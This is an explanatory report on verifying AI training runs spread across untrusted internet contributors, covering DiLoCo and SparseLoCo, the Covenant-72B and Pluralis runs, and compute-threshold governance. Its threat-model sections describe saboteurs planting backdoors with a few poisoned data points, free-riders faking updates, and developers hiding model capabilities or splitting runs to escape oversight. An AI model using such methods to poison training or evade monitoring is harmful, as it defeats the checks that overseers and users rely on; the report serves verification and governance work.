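# Verifying AI training spread across untrusted participants

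## What has to be verified when strangers train a model together?

To train an AI model, computers adjust billions of numbers, step by step, until the model's output fits the examples in a body of data. A single company usually does this in data centers that it owns or rents. Since about 2024, startups and volunteers have also trained models over the ordinary internet, on computers that belong to many independent people and firms. *Agora* (2026) describes one such run that anyone could join. In it, 330 machines, most with consumer graphics cards, trained a language model over 40 days.

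Strangers who train a model together have no particular reason to trust each other. A contributor may collect payment for work they never did, or slip something harmful into the model. The organizers may misreport what they did with everyone's work. Outsiders, including governments, may want to know how big the training run was or what data it used. Verifying a run means establishing these facts from evidence that the interested parties cannot easily fake.

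### How a training run works

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. At each training step, the computer draws a batch, a small portion of the data, and runs the model on it. A language model's task is to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The loss is a number that measures how far off the predictions were. The computer then calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if each weight rose a little, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, if the training recipe sets a step size of 0.1, a weight of 0.80 with a gradient of 0.5 becomes 0.80 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.75. Most recipes also keep running averages of earlier gradients, called the optimizer state, to steady the updates.

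Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write a step compactly as

$$(\theta_{i+1}, s_{i+1}) = f(\theta_i, s_i, d_i)$$

where θ stands for the weights, s for the optimizer state, d for the batch and f for the training procedure. A full run applies f many thousands of times. Developers save a copy of the weights now and then, and such a copy is a checkpoint. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, for instance, trained a model of 1.6 billion weights on about 4.7 million tokens per step and released a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Checkpoints, data order and settings together make up a training transcript, a record from which someone else can re-execute the run.

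Training on one machine would take far too long, so developers train many copies of the model at once. Every copy starts from the same weights and trains on its own share of the data, and then the copies average their results. Suppose a weight starts at 0.80 and three copies end the round with it at 0.74, 0.78 and 0.70. All three continue from the mean, 0.74. Inside a data center, the copies average after every step. Over the internet that is too slow, so each contributor typically takes many steps alone and then sends the total change in its weights, which researchers call a pseudo-gradient. Every participant's number affects everyone's model through the mean, but nobody can tell from the figure 0.70 alone whether the participant trained the copy, guessed the number or chose it to do harm.

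Some runs also split the model itself across machines. *SENTINEL* (2026), which proposes a method for checking such runs, gives the example of a 40-layer model spread over a chain of 40 machines, with eight such chains working in parallel. Each contributor passes intermediate results to the next machine in its chain, and it can corrupt those too.

### Three kinds of joint training

Every large model now trains on many processors at once, so the old technical sense of "distributed" no longer distinguishes one large training run from another. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) instead classifies runs by how many parties contribute computing power and how many locations it is spread across.

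| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralized: xAI's Grok 3 | Distributed: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 |
| **Many parties** | Hypothetical: several owners' chips in one building | Decentralized: Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 |

In distributed training, one organization controls all the machines but spreads them over several sites, mostly because no single site can supply enough electricity. Decentralized training uses machines that belong to many owners. Kryś and colleagues also require that no central entity coordinate the work, but they say no project had fully met that condition when they wrote. A coordinator still set the training recipe and decided which updates counted. For verification, ownership seems the more useful distinction, because a coordinator cannot physically inspect machines that belong to other people. *Verification for International AI Governance*,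 by Harack, Trager and colleagues, uses "decentralized" more loosely, for training across several data centers, which Kryś and colleagues would call distributed.

Federated learning doesn't fit a single category in the table because it is defined by how data is handled. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) defines it as many clients training a model under a central server's coordination, with each client's raw data staying where it is and only updates being sent. The clients may be billions of phones or a handful of hospitals. Google uses the method for its Gboard phone keyboard. Keeping the data local protects privacy, but the server never sees the data and so can't test whether a client's update fits it. A coordinator that hands out the data, as in *Covenant-72B* (2026), can run that test.

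### Four claims about a run

The statement "We trained this model with 10^20 FLOP, following the published recipe, on licensed text, and it is safe" makes four claims, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for another. The first is about the amount of computing, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). In the notation above, the others are about whether the machines really applied f, which batches d they applied it to, and how the model with the final weights θ behaves. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) lists similar things an inspector might want to know: total compute, training settings, properties of the data, and performance on tests.

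A hypothetical training run shows how the four differ. Ten people agree to train a small model that answers questions about home repair. The recipe assigns each person a tenth of a public collection of manuals and forum posts. Each promises 10^19 FLOP over ten days, for a total of 10^20.

Ada's graphics card ran at full load for the whole ten days, and both her electricity meter and the card's own counters show that she used 10^19 FLOP. But she used the card for a private project, and the updates she sent in were lightly altered copies of a neighbor's. She therefore reported her compute truthfully but falsely claimed to have run the prescribed computation.

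Boris runs the prescribed program with the right settings and number of steps, so his f is correct. But his data, d, is wrong because he has replaced his share of the manuals with brochures from a tool company he owns.

Now suppose that all ten participants, including Ada and Boris, had trained on exactly the declared data. The finished model may still produce advice that it is fine to work on live wiring, because the declared data includes posts by forum users who thought so and nobody had read all of it. In that case, the claim about safety would be false even though the claim about data was true.

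*DICE* (2026), a scheme for federated learning coordinated over a blockchain, notes that copying other people's updates may barely affect the model's performance. If Ada copied updates, her run could still produce a good model, so a good test score would not show that she had done any work.

Even the claim about compute can be ambiguous, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Both figures are correct, so a law that imposes duties based on a compute threshold has to specify which one counts.

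A developer who declares their training data is claiming that they used that data and nothing else. Liu and Sharma designed their system to check both whether a given piece of text was used and whether it was left out. Verifying that nothing else was used is harder. Liu and Sharma point out that statistical tests that can confirm the presence of declared data do poorly at detecting additions. Yet additions can do the most damage. A developer can inflate a score by training on the test questions, and Donaghy and colleagues warn that a few data points are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

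Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) argue in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that testing a finished model from outside has limited value, because a developer can hide what the model is able to do. An auditor who knows the training data has some idea which abilities to test for. But even a perfect training history would not resolve every concern about the model. Donaghy and colleagues built their training run so that anyone can replay any step exactly, and they acknowledge that this does not remove biases from the model. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), records might show that a developer trained a model toward a written set of principles, but how to verify in practice what goals a model was trained to follow is still an open problem.

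### Who wants to know, and who may cheat

The coordinator is the first party that needs verification, since it decides whose updates to accept and often whom to pay. It needs to know whether each contributor ran the recipe on the assigned data. Fellow contributors want to know this too, and they also want fair treatment from the coordinator and from the validators, the parties that score updates during the run. *DICE* treats validators as potentially dishonest, just as it does workers.

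Users of the finished model care more about data and behavior. Liu and Sharma consider readers of research papers, who must currently either trust a reported training run or pay to repeat it. Regulators often care most about the size of the training run, because compute roughly indicates what a model can do. Shavit distinguishes a government overseeing its own companies from countries checking on each other under a treaty. The second case demands much stronger verification, because the inspected party may have a state's resources for deception.

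Cheaters have different aims, and a check that stops one may miss another. A free-rider wants the reward without doing the work, but may still want the model to turn out well. *OPFL* (2026), a method for auditing federated learning, lists the obvious ways to free-ride: skip the computation, resend an old gradient, or make one up. A saboteur wants the model to turn out badly or contain a backdoor, and may do all the required work, so proof of effort is no defense. Either kind can also enroll under many false names, so a majority of accounts need not be a majority of people. An honest contributor whose connection drops also looks at first much like one who has stopped working.

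The coordinator can cheat as well. Avent and colleagues point out that whoever controls the server can read every incoming update and tamper with the training. Liu and Sharma also assume that whoever runs the training may cheat. In their threat model, the trainer controls the training script, data pipeline, memory and storage, and the record of the run must still be hard to forge.

A developer who hides a whole run poses a different problem because there is no record to examine. Shavit calls this developer a "covert adversary", one that breaks the rule only if it can still appear compliant. This assumption affects how reliable a check must be. A fair chance of discovery may deter a company with a reputation and assets to lose, and perhaps a free-rider with a deposit at stake, but it will do little to deter a saboteur who joined under a false identity.

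### Why one owner's data center is easier to check

Harack and colleagues argue that computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects. According to Kryś and colleagues, the largest training runs draw well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households, which makes their sites hard to hide. An inspector who can count the chips can calculate the most computation they could have done. At Shavit's figure of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, a thousand NVIDIA H100s can perform at most 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days. If the owner can show that ordinary jobs used 2.4 × 10^24 of that, at most 0.2 × 10^24 remains for anything secret.

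The same setting helps inspectors check which computation the chips ran. In Shavit's proposal, firmware on the chips saves traces of the weights at random moments. Inspectors later examine a random sample of chips, and the owner must produce a training transcript that leads to the weights found there. One party holds the entire record and is responsible for any gaps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that compute accounting also limits the computing power available for faking records. Little of this is in place yet. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-center computation cannot be verified today but could be within a few years of serious effort.

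A decentralized run has almost none of these aids to verification. Nobody has a list of the chips. Many are consumer cards, which Shavit's scheme deliberately excludes because monitoring them would mean surveilling private citizens. Each contributor controls the software that reports what its own card did, and the full record is scattered among people who may have left before anyone asks for it. Having all the chips in a single building is much less helpful, though, for verifying claims about data and behavior. Shavit observes that training a model for public benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in code and data.

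### Commitments

Many methods for checking a training run first require participants to commit to an account of what they did, before they know what they will be asked about it. Participants usually make this commitment with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly find a second file that also gives it.

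Suppose the training data consisted of one sentence, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns it into 64 characters that begin d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the sentence changes the hash to one that begins ef537f25. If a coordinator publishes the first hash before the run and later hands over the version with the full stop, anyone with a laptop can detect the mismatch. The hash does not disclose the sentence, but someone who suspects which sentence it was can hash the guess and compare. To prevent this, the coordinator mixes a long random string into the data before hashing and reveals that string only at the end.

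In *OPFL*, each client commits to its data and claimed gradients before the auditors choose whom to examine, so it cannot change them afterwards. Liu and Sharma chain the records of successive steps so that each depends on the one before, and changing an early record invalidates all later ones. Donaghy and colleagues reduce their whole run to a single hash. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies the technique to documentation by including the released model's hash in signed statements about data, code, settings and hardware, so that nobody can present those statements as describing a different model.

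A commitment fixes a claim, which may be false. Boris could have hashed the repair manuals on the first day and still trained on his brochures. To catch him, someone has to check whether the weights came from training on the committed data, either by redoing some of his work or by finding a test that needs less computation and that he could not have passed without doing the work.

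## How does training over the internet work, and how large has it become?

What contributors send in, and therefore what anyone else can check, depends largely on how much data their connections can carry. Inside a data center, machines exchange hundreds of gigabits per second. Home internet is thousands of times slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical upload speed at about 60 megabits per second and works out what sharing gradients after every step, as data centers do, would then cost for DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion weights. Each gradient value takes 32 bits, and each contributor has to send one full set and receive another:

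$$\frac{2 \times 671 \times 10^9 \times 32 \text{ bits}}{60 \times 10^6 \text{ bits per second}} \approx 716{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 8 \text{ days}$$

That covers a single training step. DeepSeek's recipe has about 235,000 of them, so the run would last some 5,000 years.

Unreliable machines also slow training. Even when Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 data-center chips of one type, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, according to *Agora*. On the internet, people also switch their computers off. If every machine has to wait for all the others at each step, the run makes little progress.

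### DiLoCo: many steps between messages

Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, in 2023. Contributors using it exchange results once per round, and a round can contain hundreds of steps:

1. Every contributor starts the round with the same weights.
2. Each trains its own copy on its own share of the data for H steps, with an ordinary optimizer.
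3. Each subtracts its final weights from the weights it started with, which gives its pseudo-gradient.
4. The contributors average their pseudo-gradients.
5. A separate "outer" optimizer applies the average to the starting weights, and everyone begins the next round from the result.

Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) writes this, for M contributors, as

$$\Delta_m = \theta^{(t-H)} - \theta_m^{(t)}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Delta_m, \qquad \theta^{(t)} = \text{OuterOpt}\left(\theta^{(t-H)}, \Delta\right)$$

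In the earlier example, a weight starts at 0.80 and three copies move it to 0.74, 0.78 and 0.70. The pseudo-gradients are 0.06, 0.02 and 0.10, and their mean is 0.06. If the outer optimizer only subtracts this mean, the weight becomes 0.74, the same as if the contributors had averaged their copies. Douillard and colleagues got much better models than this with Nesterov momentum, a rule that also carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. If those rounds had also lowered the weight, momentum would push it further down.

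DiLoCo divides the total traffic by H, the number of steps per round. Epoch AI reports that Douillard and colleagues went up to 500 steps per round with only a small loss of quality. But the copies drift apart during a round, so the method is not mathematically equivalent to sharing gradients at every step, and the penalty grows with the number of copies. Going from one copy to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates this to 10,000 copies, which is roughly 8 to the power 4.4, so the penalty would be like cutting compute by about 1.5 to the power 4.4, or a factor of six. Epoch AI calls this estimate naive, and 10,000 copies is a long way to extrapolate from eight.

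A DiLoCo contributor still sends its entire update at once and waits for the combined update before resuming training. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 refinement, divides the weights into fragments and sends each fragment's update at a different time while training continues. Each update then arrives a few steps late, which makes little difference if the delay is short. Streaming DiLoCo also sends 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, and together these changes cut the necessary bandwidth about 100-fold compared with sharing gradients at every step.

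### SparseLoCo: 64 values out of 4,096

Covenant AI, the group that trained Covenant-72B, used a descendant of DiLoCo named SparseLoCo, in which contributors send only a small part of each pseudo-gradient. For contributor r in round t, the procedure in *Covenant-72B* amounts to

$$a_r^{(t)} = \Delta_r^{(t)} + \beta e_r^{(t)}, \qquad \widehat{\Delta}_r^{(t)} = Q\left(\text{Top-}k\left(a_r^{(t)}\right)\right), \qquad e_r^{(t+1)} = a_r^{(t)} - \widehat{\Delta}_r^{(t)}$$

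Δ is the pseudo-gradient, as before, and e is a buffer of changes left unsent in earlier rounds. The contributor scales the buffer down by the factor β and adds the pseudo-gradient to get a. Top-k keeps only the k values of a that are largest in magnitude, and Q rounds them to a few bits. The contributor sends the result, Δ̂, and whatever it did not send becomes the buffer for the next round.

Suppose there are only two weights and room to send one value per round. In every round, training changes weight A by 0.05 and weight B by 0.03. In the first round, the contributor sends A's 0.05 and stores B's 0.03 in a buffer. With β at 0.95, B's total in the second round is 0.95 × 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.0585. This is larger than A's 0.05, so the contributor sends B's total. Without the buffer, B would never be updated. The designers describe this as compression without loss of information, which is slightly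 overstated because stored changes shrink by 5% each round.

All contributors then download the compressed updates of the R participants in the round and apply the same correction,

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\widehat{\Delta}_r^{(t)}$$

where α is the outer step size. Covenant AI set it to 1 for most of the run.

The saving follows from the settings. SparseLoCo cuts the weights into chunks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest values from each. A value takes 2 bits after rounding. The receiver also has to know which of the 4,096 positions it belongs to, and because 4,096 is 2 to the power 12, that takes 12 bits more. So a chunk costs 64 × 14 = 896 bits, against 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits for sending everything at full precision:

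$$\frac{4{,}096 \times 32}{64 \times 14} = \frac{131{,}072}{896} \approx 146$$

A more efficient code could in theory store each position in about 7.4 bits, raising the compression ratio to almost 220, but Covenant AI found such codes too slow to be worth using. Because contributors also send data only once every 30 steps, their traffic is about 4,400 times lower than if they shared full gradients at every step.

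The buffer makes it harder to verify an update by repeating it. It is stored on the contributor's own machine and contains leftovers from every earlier round. To reproduce the update exactly, a verifier needs that contributor's buffer and optimizer state as well as the shared weights and the right batch of data.

### Covenant-72B

In March 2026 Covenant AI presented a language model with 72 billion weights, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Nearly all of the training data was web text, with about 14 billion tokens of selected material at the end. Covenant AI describes the run as the largest collaborative one over the internet. The run was permissionless, meaning anyone could join without approval, and participants coordinated through Bittensor, a blockchain network on which people earn rewards for AI work.

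At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run. In an average round, 24.4 participants submitted updates and a validator accepted 16.9 of them, with a maximum of 20. Each participant was expected to provide at least eight NVIDIA B200 data-center chips, so a full round used about 160.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per weight per token, so this run used 6 × 72 × 10^9 × 1.1 × 10^12, or about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That figure counts only the submissions used to update the model. Roughly three in ten were discarded, and if the participants who sent them also did their training honestly, the total compute was over 40% higher. A compute threshold for open runs would have to specify whether discarded work counts.

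Each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and a measured average of 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy for about 94.5% of the time. *Covenant-72B* also reports connection speeds of at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, which are hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds. At 14 bits per value sent, one update is about 2 gigabytes. Uploading that at 110 megabits per second takes 143 seconds, and each participant must also download everyone else's update. The speeds would fit the 70 seconds if they were meant to be in megabytes, since downloading 17 updates at 500 megabytes per second takes 67 seconds. In that case the participants had much faster connections than a household would, as one would expect of people who own B200s.

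The organizers also changed the training settings during the run. When fewer participants joined than planned, they held the inner step size constant for 13,500 steps to extend the schedule. When progress stalled late in the run, they lowered α from 1 to 0.65. A training transcript must record these changes and whose updates entered each round, or nobody can re-execute the run from it.

Covenant AI compared the model with two earlier internet runs and with models trained in data centers. In one of the internet runs, the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on up to 14 machines with eight NVIDIA H100s each. Its contributors, whom the coordinator had whitelisted, used DiLoCo with 100 steps per round and 8-bit numbers. According to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*, people could take part when the project started only by renting H100s that Prime Intellect had selected,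 at about $20 an hour. In the other run, the startup Nous Research trained Consilience on its Psyche network, also with whitelisted participants. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* says Psyche is coordinated on the Solana blockchain and built on an optimizer named DeMo. Participants using DeMo communicate at every step but send only the larger changes, letting small ones accumulate until they are large enough to send.

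The centrally trained models are Meta's Llama 2 and K2, from the open-research group LLM360. Scores are the percentage of correct answers on multiple-choice tests of science, common sense and general knowledge.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained over | Internet | Internet | Internet | Data center | Data center |
| Weights (billions) | 10 | 40 | 72 | 65 | 70 |
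| Tokens (trillions) | 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B is clearly better than the earlier internet models. On MMLU, where each question has four options, Consilience did no better than guessing. Covenant-72B beats both data-center models on MMLU and ARC-Easy but trails both on four of the other tests. It was trained on little more than half as much data as Llama 2.

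Llama 2 dates from 2023 and K2 from 2024, so the table shows an internet run in 2026 reaching the level that data centers had reached two or three years earlier. The table can't isolate the effect of training over the internet, because the models also differ in data and training recipe, which Covenant AI considers the main reasons for the differences in performance. A cleaner test would be to train the same model on the same data, once over the internet and once in a data center.

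### Splitting the model between machines

SparseLoCo assumes that every participant can hold the whole model, which is why Covenant AI needed participants with eight large chips. Pluralis Research, the startup behind the 330-machine run described at the start of this report, gives each machine only a slice of the model. It split its 8.6-billion-weight model, Pluralis-8B, into seven consecutive stages and gave copies of each stage to many machines. A coordinating process, which needs no graphics card, sends a small batch of text through one machine per stage. It then sends the error signal back through the same stages so that each machine can calculate the gradients for its own slice.

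The traffic between stages would normally be too much for a home connection. Pluralis shrinks it about a hundredfold by restricting the signals to a small set of directions. Machines that hold the same stage also average a small fraction of their weights from time to time, in the background. The approach suits large models because doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the computing, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time.

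Pluralis-8B trained on 500 billion tokens in or shortly before the summer of 2026, and processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a comparable data-center setup with H100s. *Agora* records 669 arrivals and 607 departures during the 40 days. In trials with a smaller model, training still worked when machines differed in speed by a factor of ten. It got worse when fewer than about 85% of machines completed the averaging, and recovered once the operators removed the failing ones. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions that Pluralis did a public run of the same kind in 2025, with 7.5 billion weights.

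Pluralis describes it as an advantage that no participant ever has the full weights, because contributors could then share in the model's earnings without anyone taking a copy. But Pluralis's own servers saved the checkpoints, so Pluralis, as the operator, may have had the full weights. The arrangement also makes outside inspection difficult, because a contributor with one-seventh of a model can't test the whole and has to rely on the operator for any claim about how the finished model behaves.

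### Sending text instead of weights

Reinforcement learning needs much less bandwidth. Developers use it after the initial training, often to improve a model's reasoning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Writing the attempts takes a lot of computing, but the results are only text. Contributors can also write them with a copy of the model that is two to five updates old, so they can keep working while new weights download.

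Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used this division of labor to train an existing model with 32 billion weights. More than 800 machines generated attempts, using four times as much computing in total as the machines that did the training. Epoch AI considered it the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run as of December 2025. An inspector of such a run needs to check that contributors generated their text with the version of the model they claim to have used, and doesn't need to verify pseudo-gradients from them.

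Federated consortia, whose members keep their own data, can use the same cycle of local steps and averaging as DiLoCo.

### How far it could grow

According to Epoch AI, the largest decentralized runs grew about 600,000-fold between 2020 and the end of 2025, or 20-fold a year, while the largest training runs of any kind were growing fivefold a year. Decentralized runs were about 1,000 times smaller than the runs that trained leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five and a half years.

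Bandwidth probably won't prevent larger training runs over the internet. INTELLECT-1 used only DiLoCo and 8-bit numbers to reduce communication. If it had used 4-bit numbers and sent only a quarter of the values, the same connections could have supported a model eight times as large. Developers usually increase the training data in proportion to the model's size, so training that model would take about 64 times as much computation. Epoch AI concludes that frontier-scale training over the internet is likely technically feasible, though some of these methods haven't been tested at scale and each slightly reduces the model's quality.

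The harder problem is gathering enough chips, though plenty exist. Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of AI computing at 15.7 million H100-equivalents, and the largest data centers each hold less than 2% of it. Strangers will lend only a fraction of this stock, and two precedents suggest how large that fraction might be. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. A hundred days at that rate would yield about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, comparable to the run behind GPT-4. Bitcoin's participants, who expect to make money, have built some $30 billion worth of equipment. The same sum would pay for an AI site of about a gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

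From these precedents Epoch AI infers that decentralized networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger. The baseline matters here, and it seems to be off in one place. Epoch AI credits Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, with 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, but Folding@home's peak was less than three times that. Covenant AI's published settings allow a check. Each participant processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step for 30 steps, or 11.8 million tokens in a 20-minute window. At six FLOP per weight per token, 16.9 participants with a 72-billion-weight model come to

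$$\frac{16.9 \times 11.8 \times 10^6 \times 6 \times 72 \times 10^9}{1{,}200 \text{ seconds}} \approx 7 \times 10^{16} \text{ FLOP per second}$$

Counting the rejected participants raises the figure only to about 10^17. Compared with the lower figure, Folding@home was 34 times larger, and a frontier data center, which Epoch AI puts at 3 × 10^20 FLOP per second, is about 4,000 times larger. These ratios are close to the range of 30 to 3,000, so the conclusion probably stands. But the network itself was much further behind the frontier than the 300-fold gap Epoch AI reports for it.

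Epoch AI forecasts that decentralized developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computing this decade. The comparison to Bitcoin is the weakest part of the case for faster growth, because people built Bitcoin's network for a reliable payout. A jointly trained model would need to earn similar money before people would build on that scale for it.

### What has happened since

If the 20-fold trend held, the largest decentralized run should have reached roughly 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B used less than 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the later projects that publish their figures are smaller. The estimates in this table assume six FLOP per weight per token.

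| Run | Who could contribute | Weights | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Whitelisted | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience (2025) | Whitelisted | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Anyone | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Anyone | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 |
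| Teutonic-I (2026) | Anyone | 8.6 billion | Not published | Not published |

Two pioneers of training over the internet have changed focus. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, its larger successor to INTELLECT-2, in a centralized setting. After Consilience, Nous Research said in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that it would move from proving that the network works to making good models with it. It planned to run a series of small experiments to find a better training recipe, and to further train a 36-billion-weight model that ByteDance had already built, which takes far less computing than training a model from scratch.

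Covenant AI later broke with Bittensor, and a project named Teutonic has since used the same section of the network for a different kind of training, in which participants compete rather than average their work. Each competitor downloads the current best checkpoint, trains it further in any way they like, and submits the result for a duel with that checkpoint. If the challenger predicts text measurably better on a fresh sample, it becomes the new "king" and everyone else starts from there. According to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the contest ran for 70 days from June 2, 2026, and challengers won 203 of the 2,163 duels.

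The winning model has 8.6 billion weights, despite the name, and averages 62.3% over 11 tests, against 57.6% for Covenant-72B. On MMLU it scores 75.3%, against 67.1%. These are striking results for a model an eighth of the size, and bandwidth hardly matters because participants only pass on an occasional 17-gigabyte checkpoint. Almost nothing about the training is on record. The organizers prescribed no dataset, method or amount of computing, and they have not published the names of the 12 datasets used for evaluation or any analysis of whether test questions leaked into training. Teutonic's rules address only one of the four claims that one can make about a run, the model's performance. Nobody could tell from its records whether the contest as a whole had crossed a compute threshold.

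A much smaller project, CrowdGPT, was recruiting volunteers in December 2026 to train *Crowd-v1* together. The model has about 658 million weights, less than a hundredth as many as Covenant-72B, and they are still random numbers. The project generated them from a fixed seed and published their SHA-256 hashes, so everyone can at least confirm that they are starting from the same weights.

The most substantial technical advance of the year was Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, from April 2026, although Google has no need of strangers' computers. In ordinary DiLoCo, one slow or broken group of chips holds up everyone at the end of the round. Decoupled DiLoCo removes this wait by letting each group, or "learner", train continuously and send fragments of its weights to a central synchronizer. After a short grace period for stragglers, the synchronizer merges whatever has arrived and sends the result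 back. Learners that miss a merge catch up later.

To test this, Google simulated breakdowns in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, with each chip failing once a year on average, so that one failed about every 26 seconds. Conventional training that could continue on fewer chips after a failure and expand again later spent 58% of its time on useful work. With eight decoupled learners, the figure was 88%, and the 5-billion-weight models produced by the two methods scored about the same on tests. In separate comparisons without failures, quality held up in models of up to 9 billion weights. When learners ran at different speeds and the synchronizer didn't wait for slower ones, the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding a brief grace period brought it back to 37.0.

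This is distributed training in this report's terms, because Google owns all the chips. The method makes it easier for one company to spread a run over distant sites or borrow idle machines for a few hours. It also makes runs harder to repeat, because the final weights depend on which fragments arrived in time. Google therefore logs the order of events so that its engineers can replay a run exactly.

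Strangers could not adopt the design as it stands. The synchronizer weights each learner's contribution by

$$w = \text{tokens} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{steps}}$$

using counts that the learner reports about itself. Within one company nobody gains by inflating them. In an open run, a contributor that doubled its token count without changing its step count would quadruple its influence on the model.

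## Can regulators still detect large training runs that are spread out?

Laws on powerful AI mostly define which models they cover by the amount of computing used to train them. Researchers call this compute governance. It assumes that computing power roughly indicates what a model can do, and that nobody can use large amounts of it unnoticed. The second assumption depends on developers keeping their chips together.

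Developers have good reasons to train large models at a single site. Rahman (2026) points out in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that chips in one building can exchange data over very fast links, that one crew can maintain them all, and that a run on shared memory recovers more easily from broken chips. Such a site is conspicuous because grid operators notice its power use, satellites photograph the buildings, and the few companies that make such chips know who bought thousands of them. Kryś and colleagues cite projections that the largest runs will need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which would make the sites even easier to detect.

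Training methods that work over slow connections weaken this second assumption. Harack and colleagues plan for the worst case, in which developers can split a run among distant sites with almost no loss of efficiency. They conclude that inspectors would then have to check small data centers as well as large ones.

### Limits on runs and limits on clusters

Some thresholds apply to a whole training run, and others to a cluster, a group of connected chips in one place. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest of both kinds, in a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s, which together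 cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

| Applies to | Rule | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Proposed treaty | 10^22 FLOP for monitoring, 10^24 for a ban | Proposal |
| Training run | EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Law since 2024 |
| Training run | California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Law since 2025 |
| Training run | US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Repealed in January 2025 |
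| Cluster | Proposed treaty | 16 H100-equivalents | Proposal |
| Cluster | US Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100s | Repealed in January 2025 |

The run thresholds determine who has extra duties, such as safety testing or reporting. Officials can't see from outside how many FLOP a run uses, but they can count chips, so a cluster threshold helps them decide where to look. According to Rahman, the US order and the rule proposed to implement it counted only chips connected at more than 300 gigabits per second. Under that definition, no number of chips communicating over the ordinary internet would have formed a cluster.

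The treaty's cluster limit looks extreme for a single group of chips. Sixteen H100s running at half their theoretical speed perform about 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so to reach the ban they would need

$$\frac{10^{24}}{8 \times 10^{15}} \approx 1.25 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds} \approx 4 \text{ years}$$

and to reach California's threshold they would need 400 years. The limit makes sense only because several groups can work together. It also leaves a gap lower down. The same 16 chips would pass 10^22 FLOP, where a run needs approval, in about two weeks. Between 10^22 and 10^24, the treaty would therefore depend heavily on developers asking for approval.

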